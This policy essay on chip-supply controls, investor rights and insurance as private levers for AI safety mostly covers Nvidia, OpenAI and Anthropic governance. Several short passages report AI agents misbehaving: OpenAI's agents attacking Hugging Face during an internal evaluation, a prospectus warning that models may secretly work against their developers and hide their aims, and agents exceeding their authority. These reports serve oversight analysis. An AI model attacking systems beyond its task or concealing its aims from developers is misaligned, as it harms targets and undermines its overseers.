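Location checks would do little to make American developers build AI more safely. OpenAI and Anthropic don't hide their main data centres from their suppliers, and no one can tell from a chip's location whether its user tested a model.

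Requiring chips to have a licence to run would be more useful. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a chip to verify an active licence before it works. He wants to stop smuggling, but a regulator could in principle renew such licences only for developers that had passed a safety audit. People would still judge the audits, but a chip without an active licence would not work, even if its owner needed nothing more from the chipmaker.

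Nvidia opposes building remote shut-off into its chips. According to ETN's *Nvidia tyrmää ajatukset takaovista ja tappokytkimistä*, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that Nvidia's chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and never will. He argued that nobody could fully protect such a function from hackers or hostile states. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which gave the American government a way to read encrypted messages and proved technically unreliable. He also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping control of a customer's handbrake.

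The security objection is serious, because a switch that could stop a million chips would be a very attractive target. But Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not want to depend on chips that an American company or its government could turn off.

Reber accepted monitoring software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. Nvidia launched such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting AI chips) outside the United States. The tool verifies each chip's identity and location for government audits, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly as many as a single large data centre might hold. Nvidia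 will also inspect sites after delivery but has not said how it will penalise customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Nvidia can therefore monitor chips after selling them if it makes monitoring a condition of sale. Foster says Nvidia's representatives also privately admitted to him that they could build location tracking into the chips, but would not commit to it in writing. The industry's association, to which Nvidia belongs, has said the proposed requirements may be infeasible.

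### Customers that Nvidia already refuses

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan to keep its chips from reaching China. More than half of its existing customers in those countries failed the first round of approvals but could make changes and reapply. The report relied on three anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it (SMARTmania, *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI*).

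Nvidia also reportedly refuses to sell to companies that rent more than half their chips to Chinese customers, though accounts of this rule differ. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an order to earn at least 51% of revenue outside China. Newstream's *Čína našla cestu k americkým AI čipům bez jejich dovozu*, citing the *Financial Times*, describes spoken advice to data-centre operators about future contracts.

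The most useful precedent for a safety condition is Nvidia's decision in 2025 to put Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major customer, on a "no sell" list after a site visit. Huang told senators that some Megaspeed employees had not wanted Nvidia's representatives to examine their systems, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed well before the US government restricted exports to the company in November 2026. An AI supplier could similarly refuse to supply any developer that turned away a safety inspector.

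However, this account comes from an interested witness. Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and several senators did not believe parts of his testimony. He said he had no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but accepted that others had smuggled Nvidia's chips into China. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video-game chipmaker.

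Huang said in his defence that "knowing our customers' customers is harder to do" and that no company can stop smuggling alone, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. If Nvidia struggles to find out who has its chips, it will struggle even more to find out which tests those users ran.

All these refusals concern China and the export laws. Nvidia did more than those laws required in some cases, but it did so while investigations were under way and Congress was considering stricter bills. A credible threat of AI safety legislation might also lead it to impose safety conditions.

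### A hypothetical safety condition

Nvidia came closest to setting its own safety condition in an October 2026 interview, when Bloomberg asked Huang whether he would stop supplying a developer that was building unsafe AI. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied. He said he would talk to the customer first, because Nvidia doesn't run other companies and its technology is general-purpose. He did not say how Nvidia would decide that an AI system was unsafe.

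In September, Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein that companies should not ship models they can't control, and he supported the use of auditors, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026). If Nvidia required a favourable audit before each large delivery, it would not have to judge safety itself, but Huang has not proposed this. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026), he thinks the current level of concern is unwarranted and no new laws are necessary.

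A hypothetical answer gives developers little reason to change their behaviour. They don't know which tests Nvidia would expect, who would carry them out or how long they would have to correct a failure. Nvidia could also keep the promise without refusing anyone if it never found a customer's AI unsafe.

### Export controls and the bills before Congress

The American government already uses the chip supply chain to exclude customers, but its policy has changed repeatedly. In May 2025 the Trump administration lifted limits that President Biden had imposed on sales to many countries, and in August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the proceeds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let Nvidia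 sell China the more powerful H200.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. In November the department issued an interim rule targeting a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad.

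That month, Huang's relationship with Alice Huang became a political scandal because US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the allegation unfounded. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the directors. The affair strengthened support in Congress for stricter chip laws.

| Bill | Main effect | Progress by early December 2026 |
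|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Makes chipmakers check for smuggling and report it | In the Senate's defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars China from buying or remotely using the most advanced chips | In the Senate's defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | In the Senate's defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the government control cloud access as it controls exports | Passed the House only |
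| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected | Passed the Senate in May |

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House has commented on the texts of two of these bills but has not endorsed any. The two chambers must still agree on the defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, sees up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures under discussion will pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

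The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March, but reports disagree about how much the act would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional press release, says it mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it does not require chipmakers to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and lets them count their existing security practices toward compliance.

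The main provisions of all five bills concern where chips go and who uses them, not whether developers test their models. Still, the bills could prepare the way for a safety law by creating records of who holds advanced chips and by getting chipmakers used to checking customers after a sale.

Opponents fear that controls will drive customers away. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. A safety condition could have the same effect on chips if only American companies applied it. But the satellite rules restricted sales abroad, and most frontier developers are American. To avoid a safety condition, they would have to find another source for hundreds of thousands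 of advanced chips.

### What Nvidia would gain or lose

Nvidia sells chips to nearly every frontier developer and has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Like the investor with equal stakes in the worked example, it should prefer that all of them be careful. It also has less reason than SpaceX to use safety as a pretext for harming a particular developer.

Nvidia's income depends on how much computing developers buy. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing, so a developer that needed 100,000 chips might need 120,000 with such monitoring. A long pause in training would reduce demand for chips. Nvidia therefore has a financial reason to support safety measures that use more chips and to resist those that slow development.

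Huang's public positions fit this pattern. He wants the industry to accelerate monitoring and containment technology, and he disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Nvidia sells such technology. In September it introduced a platform that confines AI agents and that Nvidia says can isolate a misbehaving agent within milliseconds. The platform's monitor runs on Nvidia chips. These tools may still be worth having, but a developer can install them and skip other precautions.

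In September 2026 Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It covers each company's own internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so a duty to make other companies behave safely would go well beyond it.

At present, Nvidia could probably afford to refuse a customer. Senator John Kennedy put its profit margin on chips at 75%. At that rate, Nvidia would lose $7.5 billion in profit by turning down a $10 billion order, but only $1.5 billion if other buyers took 80% of those chips at the same price. But the refused developer would have a strong reason to invest in other companies' chips, and Nvidia might never win it back.

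### The choice of a chipmaker as enforcer

A condition on Nvidia's chip sales would affect more developers than one from any single cloud provider. A condition from TSMC would affect even more, because it would also cover Google's and Amazon's chips. Nvidia has already vetted many foreign customers, inspected their premises and reportedly turned away more than half the buyers in one region. It could use much of the same process to require an audit certificate.

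TSMC would be the hardest enforcer for developers to evade, but it could not easily target just one of them. To punish one careless developer, it might have to reduce supply to a chip designer, such as Nvidia, that also serves careful ones. TSMC also depends on American technology and must follow American export rules, so setting a supply condition that the US government opposed could put it in a difficult position.

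Nvidia can target individual developers more precisely, but its record shows the danger of leaving enforcement to one company's discretion. Its chief executive was personally involved with an executive of a customer under suspicion. After he resigned, a president who opposed restrictions on AI pressed the board to reinstate him. If Nvidia set a safety condition by itself, a developer with enough influence in Washington might try to have it removed. An independent auditor and a published standard would make such pressure easier to notice, and a legal duty to refuse uncertified customers would make it harder for Nvidia to give in.

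## Investors' legal rights and past conduct

Nvidia owns shares in several of the developers that buy its chips. A shareholder can have rights that a supplier lacks, such as a vote, a seat on the board or access to internal reports, and can refuse to put in more money later. Investors could use any of these powers to demand safety work. They have already made funding for OpenAI conditional on a change at the company, but they wanted a more conventional business with no limit on their profits.

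### What investors can demand, and when

*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes how investors usually gain control of a start-up as it grows. A venture capital firm that leads a large funding round normally gets a seat on the board, while smaller investors may get to appoint a board observer or receive regular information. Investors can often veto strategic decisions long before they have a majority of the votes. They also use what they learn from inside the company to decide whether to invest again.

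| Right | When it is strongest | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | While the board is small | The other directors can outvote the investor |
| Veto | When the company needs consent for a listed decision | It covers only what the contract lists |
| Money paid in stages | When the company is short of cash | It ends with the last payment |
| Loan covenant | Before the lender pays out | The lender may not want to declare a default |
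| Shareholder vote | When no one holds a majority | Founders often do |
| Disclosure at a stock listing | Just before the sale | The company has to describe a danger, not reduce it |

A veto would be the most direct way to enforce a safety condition. Weiss notes that an ordinary company can grant one in its charter or in an agreement with shareholders. For example, an investor offering $5 billion could require an outside evaluator's approval before the company released any model above an agreed level of capability. The investor would have to negotiate this condition before investing, and a founder with other offers could refuse.

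Lenders have more reason than shareholders to dislike gambles, because a bondholder receives the same interest whether the company doubles in value or merely survives. Anthropic's bonds have a BB+ rating, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. OpenAI also plans to borrow but has no rating from the main agencies, which could make its loans more expensive, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). A borrower in that position might accept a covenant on outside audits in return for a lower interest rate. However, a lender only needs the company to stay solvent until the loan falls due, so it has little reason to care about harm to outsiders that leaves the borrower able to pay.

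### What OpenAI's investors asked for

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it announced a for-profit company that could raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it, and most of the directors held no shares. Microsoft had committed more than $13 billion by 2024, but it had only a nonvoting observer on the board, and it gave up that role in July 2024.

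The structure also capped investors' profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they invested, and later investors reportedly had lower caps. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

On paper, investors could therefore neither run OpenAI nor profit without limit. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, but he is chief executive again today. Weiss argues more generally that formal control of an AI start-up can mean little if someone else controls the money, computing power or knowledge it needs. Even a director who cares only about the public interest may give in to profit-seeking investors if the company would otherwise fail.

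In late 2024, investors made OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round conditional on the company changing its structure and removing its profit cap within two years, according to a Reuters report that Weiss cites. OpenAI then proposed giving its nonprofit a large shareholding in place of control.

Critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California in April 2025 to block OpenAI's plan. OpenAI revised the plan the following month to keep some nonprofit control, and completed the change that October. Its shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises in value with the company, which suggests that the profit caps are gone, although critics complained in November 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed the details.

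The investors' condition was specific and easy to check, and it had a deadline. A safety condition could take the same form. For example, investors could hold back a quarter of their money until an agreed evaluator had confirmed that the company's security met a published standard. But the investors of 2024 wanted something that would increase their returns, whereas a safety condition might reduce them. The pressure to keep the nonprofit in control came from campaigners, former employees and a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

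OpenAI's current funding round gives investors another opportunity. In September 2026 the company wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand was weak. By 1 December OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to decide. Exame, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI is using up billions of dollars a month and had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter.

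A company that cannot fill a funding round should be unusually willing to accept conditions. But investors' stated complaint is about price. They think OpenAI and Anthropic should not have such similar valuations when Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was much smaller, at $567 million. A safety condition that slowed OpenAI's growth would make the investment look even worse to them, unless they expected the condition to prevent an expensive accident.

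### OpenAI's delayed listing

A stock listing would require OpenAI to disclose much more about its risks. The company filed a confidential prospectus in June 2026 but has not sold shares to the public. It was then leaning towards waiting until 2027, after bankers warned that volatile technology shares could deter small investors, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026). It now aims to list in the first half of 2027.

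In September Altman gave safety as the reason for delaying OpenAI's IPO. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had a lot to do to meet the demands of safety and alignment. He may well have meant it, since OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with the attack on Hugging Face. But three months earlier the company already had a commercial reason to wait, so the delay is weak evidence that safety concerns can hold up a listing.

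OpenAI also said in June that some of what it wanted to do was probably easier as a private company. If that includes expensive safety work, staying private would protect the work from shareholders who object to the cost. It would also delay a full prospectus, where outsiders could read about the company's risks.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Some of Anthropic's early funders already worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led a $580 million round the following year. Spark Capital led the next round, in 2023, and Google took part. As part of that round, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors. Investors were thus willing to give outsiders some of the control they might otherwise have had.

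Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic divided control between the trust and its seven founders.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One vote per share, 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% of the total | No |
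| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's share structure with similar ones that founders of other companies have used to keep control, and with that of the *New York Times*. Extra votes for founders also make the results of shareholder votes harder to interpret. If a founder holds 60% of the votes and opposes a safety proposal, the proposal gets only 30% overall even when three quarters of the other votes support it.

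### Why a buyer of shares cannot vote in a safety rule

Suppose a pension fund buys a tenth of Anthropic's Class A shares and proposes that the company release no major model without an outside evaluator's approval.

1. The fund's shares carry about 5% of the total vote. Even if every other Class A shareholder supports the proposal, it gets 49.9%, and the founders' single Class F share can defeat it with 50.1%. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that this share's votes count on shareholder proposals.
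2. Amazon and Google can't make up the difference, because Class N shares have no vote on such matters. If they sell their shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A, but all Class A shares together still have only 49.9%.
3. The fund could try to persuade the founders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If a simple majority decides, the fund needs four of them.
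4. If the founders refuse, the fund could try to replace the directors. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' share decides the election of the other three.
5. The fund could then turn to the trust. Under the trust's original design, its trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Very large majorities of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent, but the founders' votes make that hard for outsiders. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

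The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some stock options, so outside investors control less than 49.9% of the vote.

The fund could also sue, but it would probably lose. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A shareholder could argue that a reckless release upset this balance, but Weiss finds that courts rarely second-guess how directors use their discretion.

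Public shareholders may have to wait a long time for more influence. The founders' special share will lapse once most of them have left, and the board will then split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Shareholders who wanted a different policy would have to win elections over several years, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

### Whether the trust can replace investors as a check

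Anthropic's arrangement protects it from shareholders who want faster releases. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities because of its public purpose, even if this hurts its shareholders in the short term.

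But the same rules protect the company from shareholders who want more caution. If the founders decided to rush a dangerous model, the trust would be the main formal check on them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust acts through the directors it elects and can remove, rather than dismissing the chief executive directly.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they don't share the main weakness of credit rating agencies. Weiss worries that being disinterested doesn't make outsiders good at spotting danger. Some safety failures happen because managers put profit first, but others happen because nobody recognises the problem, and founders usually know more about their technology than outside directors do. thezvi similarly thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes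 from global health. The board's separate safety and risk committee currently consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

The two could still do the job well if they had access to independent evaluators, such as the METR employees who already work inside the company. The prospectus gives the trust power over who sits on the board, but a good decision about a particular model would depend on what the directors knew.

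Weiss also argues that such structures deter investors, who rely on their usual rights to protect themselves from bad managers. Public benefit corporations received only 707 investments between 2013 and 2019, while venture capital firms made about 50,000 in total. Anthropic had no difficulty attracting investors, which fits his view that a few elite start-ups have enough bargaining power to adopt such structures anyway. A smaller developer with the same structure might not find investors.

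### What the listing revealed

Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November. It planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold about 980 million at $83, including some of the founders' own. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal also lists AMD, Broadcom and TSMC as buyers. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, but by 1 December the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, somewhat less than at the offer price.

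Anthropic warned investors extensively in its S-1 filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page document. The company said that advanced AI might pose existential risks to humanity. It also disclosed that its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a model that secretly worked against its developers could undermine that research. Anthropic added that it might become less able to measure whether models are safe, because they have become better at hiding their aims.

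A private company could have kept these useful admissions to itself. Shareholders could also sue a company that made false claims about its safety work in a prospectus. But the duty to disclose does not require a company to fix the problems it describes, and a clear warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they did not know. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares.

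The strong demand does not prove that investors think the risks are small. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and its bonds would do equally badly if AI killed everyone. Investors can't protect themselves by buying something else, so the chance of extinction gives them no reason to pay less. But if they saw a 10% chance that an accident would bankrupt Anthropic and leave the rest of the economy intact, its shares should be worth about 10% less. The company would have a financial reason to show that it had reduced the danger.

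A share price can put pressure on founders even when other shareholders can't outvote them. At $83 a share, the founders' Class A shares were worth about $141 billion, so a 10% fall would cost them about $14 billion on paper. The pressure would favour caution only if shareholders feared an accident more than falling behind a competitor.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the sale, so refusing it more money would have had little immediate effect. The private placement still gave investors a better chance to set conditions than the public sale, where buyers could only accept the terms or stay out. A few large buyers in the placement could have asked for a contractual right to see evaluators' reports.

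### Whether investors want caution

Some investors have more reason than others to want a developer to be careful. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and all other listed companies together are worth $60 trillion. Skipping a long safety test can raise the developer's value by $30 billion, but the untested model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts the developer and cuts the other companies' value by 10%, or $6 trillion.

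| | Owns 1% of the developer only | Owns 1% of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the test | $300 million | $300 million |
| Expected loss on the developer | $150 million | $150 million |
| Expected loss on other companies | None | $600 million |
| Net result | Gains $150 million | Loses $450 million |

The investor who owns shares only in the developer wants the test only if the chance of disaster is above 2%, while the investor who owns part of every company wants it if the chance is above 0.4%. A large pension fund resembles the second investor and could be an ally for the public, because it bears some of the harm that a developer causes to others.

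A serious weakness of the argument is that other companies may also benefit from better AI. If the early release raised their value by 0.1%, the diversified investor would gain another $600 million and would want to skip the test too. The table also leaves out deaths and losses to people who own no shares, so even a fund that owns the whole market would accept more risk than the public should.

A diversified fund also has few ways to act on its interest in Anthropic's conduct. It could afford a large campaign to avoid losing $450 million, but it couldn't win the vote. Funds that track a stock index can't easily refuse to buy the shares. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and if it joined, funds that copy that index would have to buy its shares whatever their managers thought of its safety work.

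Venture capital funds are diversified in another way, which makes them less cautious. Weiss explains that most start-ups fail, so these funds rely on enormous profits from a few to cover the losses. Such a fund may prefer a 10% chance of a $20 billion company to a certain $1 billion one, because the average result is twice as high and its other investments can absorb a failure. It has no similar reason to consider the damage a failed company does to outsiders.

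Weiss thinks OpenAI's profit cap gives investors less to gain from taking such risks, but could also make some of them less willing to pay for safety. Strict safety standards often cost money now and increase a company's value only later, and an investor whose profit has nearly reached the cap would get little of that later gain.

The Japanese company SoftBank shows how a delay at an AI company can hurt an investor with a large stake in it. Hopes for OpenAI's listing had lifted SoftBank's shares to record highs, but they fell by as much as 12% on 26 June, after the report that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to list. Shareholders were reacting to a later payout rather than to a safety measure. But a long pause in releasing models could also delay OpenAI's profits, and SoftBank's shareholders would probably dislike that for the same reason.

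Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and both own other businesses that an AI disaster could damage. But Weiss points out that large technology companies often invest in start-ups to get early access to new technology or to create demand for their own products. A profit cap would do little to restrain them, and a pause in Anthropic's training could reduce their sales of computing. Google also trains frontier models itself, so it would have to bear the cost of any safety condition it wanted all developers to meet.

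## Insurance on offer to AI developers and designs to extend it

Investors may gain when a developer takes big risks, but insurers, like lenders, do not, so insurers should favour caution. In practice, many are securing the right to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and the few that specialise in AI offer frontier developers far less cover than a serious accident would require.

### Exclusions for generative AI

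American insurers write most business liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, these forms have included optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Insurance Journal (2026) describes narrower versions that exclude only advertising injury, or only harm from a company's products and completed work.

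The broadest exclusion applies to any claim "arising out of" generative AI. National Law Review warns that this phrase can apply more broadly than businesspeople expect. A builder who used AI for one cost estimate might lose cover for a later accident if the estimate contributed to it.

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of AI exclusions in filings from 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 of these were already in force. Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* attributes all 2,369 to general liability policies, but the original count also covers other lines, such as professional liability.

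These figures count the exclusions insurers may use, not the policies that contain one. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, for example, adopts the standard forms automatically but told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions, so competition may limit how often insurers use them.

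An insurer that excludes AI from coverage has no financial reason to ask whether a customer uses it safely. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this regulating "by withdrawal". Such exclusions may slow sales of AI, but they penalise careful and careless developers alike.

### Cover for users and cover for developers

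Most of the new AI policies protect businesses that use AI. For example, the insurer Cowbell plans to start selling small and medium-sized firms a policy for AI agents that exceed their authority or expose data in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. CSIS puts the highest limits among specialist insurers at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

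*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions to see which dangers insurers will accept. It found that insurers offer to cover familiar failures, such as a model that invents facts or gradually becomes less accurate. The hardest new problem was the failure of one underlying model that thousands of businesses use. The comparison relies mostly on public descriptions of the products, so it probably overstates what insurers would pay. Hunton notes that some policies exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain, which could rule out most advanced models.

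Frontier developers face much larger claims. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was already putting its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement, five times OpenAI's cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that much insurance isn't available.

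Anthropic warned in its S-1 that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Anthropic also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving", according to National Law Review, but investors still bought its shares a few weeks later.

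They could have insisted on better cover, as oil ports have done. Nearly all major oil ports required tankers to carry liability insurance, so in 2012 the United States and its European allies were able to cut Iran's oil exports by denying tankers that insurance. A cloud provider or a large customer could similarly refuse to deal with an uninsured AI developer. Without such a requirement, a developer can go uninsured. $50 million is about half a day of what Anthropic will pay SpaceX for computing at the full rate, so the threat of losing a policy of that size is not much of a deterrent.

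Insurers of businesses that use AI could also put pressure on developers indirectly, by charging customers less if they choose an audited model. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now, because such a failure could hit too many customers at once. An insurer that follows this advice owes nothing when the model fails, so it has little reason to examine the developer.

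### What specialist insurers test

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, has created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. To be certified, a company has its safeguards audited and lets testers attack its agent, for example by trying to make it reveal private data or take actions its user did not authorise. An insurer can use the results to decide whether to offer cover and at what price.

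Such tests go well beyond the questionnaires of early cyber insurance. They also partly make up for the lack of past claims, since an insurer can run an agent through thousands of simulated tasks and count its mistakes. Trout and colleagues think test scores could substitute for claims data, which soon goes out of date when the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months.

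But a test of a finished agent reveals little about how a frontier developer trains its models, protects them from theft or runs them internally. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, which an audit of OpenAI's business products might not have covered.

Insurance does not appear to have changed frontier developers' practices much so far. Insurers sell the largest AI companies specialist policies partly to reassure regulators and investors, and the simulation tests for these policies work as a kind of audit. However, no frontier developer is widely reported to have delayed a release because an insurer demanded it. No insurer asked for the expensive new monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has 37 authors, including employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who do not speak for their companies.

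### Compulsory cover from a specialist mutual

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout mainly proposes a law requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes. It would require a lot of cover, but only for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and it would bar developers from using an insurer they wholly own. Such an insurer, known as a pure captive, can offer tax and administrative advantages, but the developer still bears every loss and no outsider has a financial reason to check the developer's safety.

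The law would encourage a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. With only one insurer, developers could not shop around for a more lenient one. If the mutual required an outside security audit, every member would have to pay for one, so none would fall behind its rivals by doing so. Of the insurance designs, this one comes closest to replacing an agreement between competitors.

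If five equal members of a mutual insurer share $20 billion of cover, an accident at one could cost each of them $4 billion, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. But the members own the insurer, and all five may also want to avoid expensive standards. The mutual might penalise the least careful member while keeping the general standard low. It would need independent directors or a public regulator to prevent this.

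Trout prefers a liability regime that is no-fault, so that victims need not prove carelessness, and exclusive, so that only the developer pays. Exclusive liability makes it clear who must insure, but it would also protect chipmakers and cloud providers from claims, which would remove one of their reasons to police developers.

The proposal would not cover small accidents or faults that mainly harm the developer's own customers. It also can't create new insurance capacity. Trout estimates that the most cover any company can buy is about $20 billion, a tenth of the $200 billion accident in the earlier example. A legislature could require more, but the developers would have to put up most of the money. Developers might also use the mutual's inspections as an argument against direct regulation, as British boiler owners did with theirs.

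### Layers of private cover

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes starting with the wider market for AI agents. Trout and colleagues expect that large businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. No single insurer would need to risk that much, because a large customer can stack policies from several insurers in a tower. For example, one insurer might pay the first $50 million of a loss, another the next $150 million and a group of others the next $800 million, giving the customer $1 billion of cover. A $100 million loss would then cost the first two insurers $50 million each and the rest nothing.

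To make this possible, the insurance industry would build eight things:

- a shared database of AI incidents;
- models of how one failure could hit many customers;
- safety standards;
- clear contract terms;
- ways to assess customers before selling them cover;
- prices that reflect test results;
- continuous monitoring;
- a common way to handle and learn from claims.

Each part is more useful once the others exist, so no insurer has much reason to build the first one alone. A competitor could also benefit from a shared database without helping to pay for it. Insurers overcame such problems in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

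Under one part of the plan, insurers would work with frontier developers to check how businesses use the developers' models and whether safeguards remain switched on. This could make users more careful, but it would give developers another role in supervising others without subjecting them to similar supervision.

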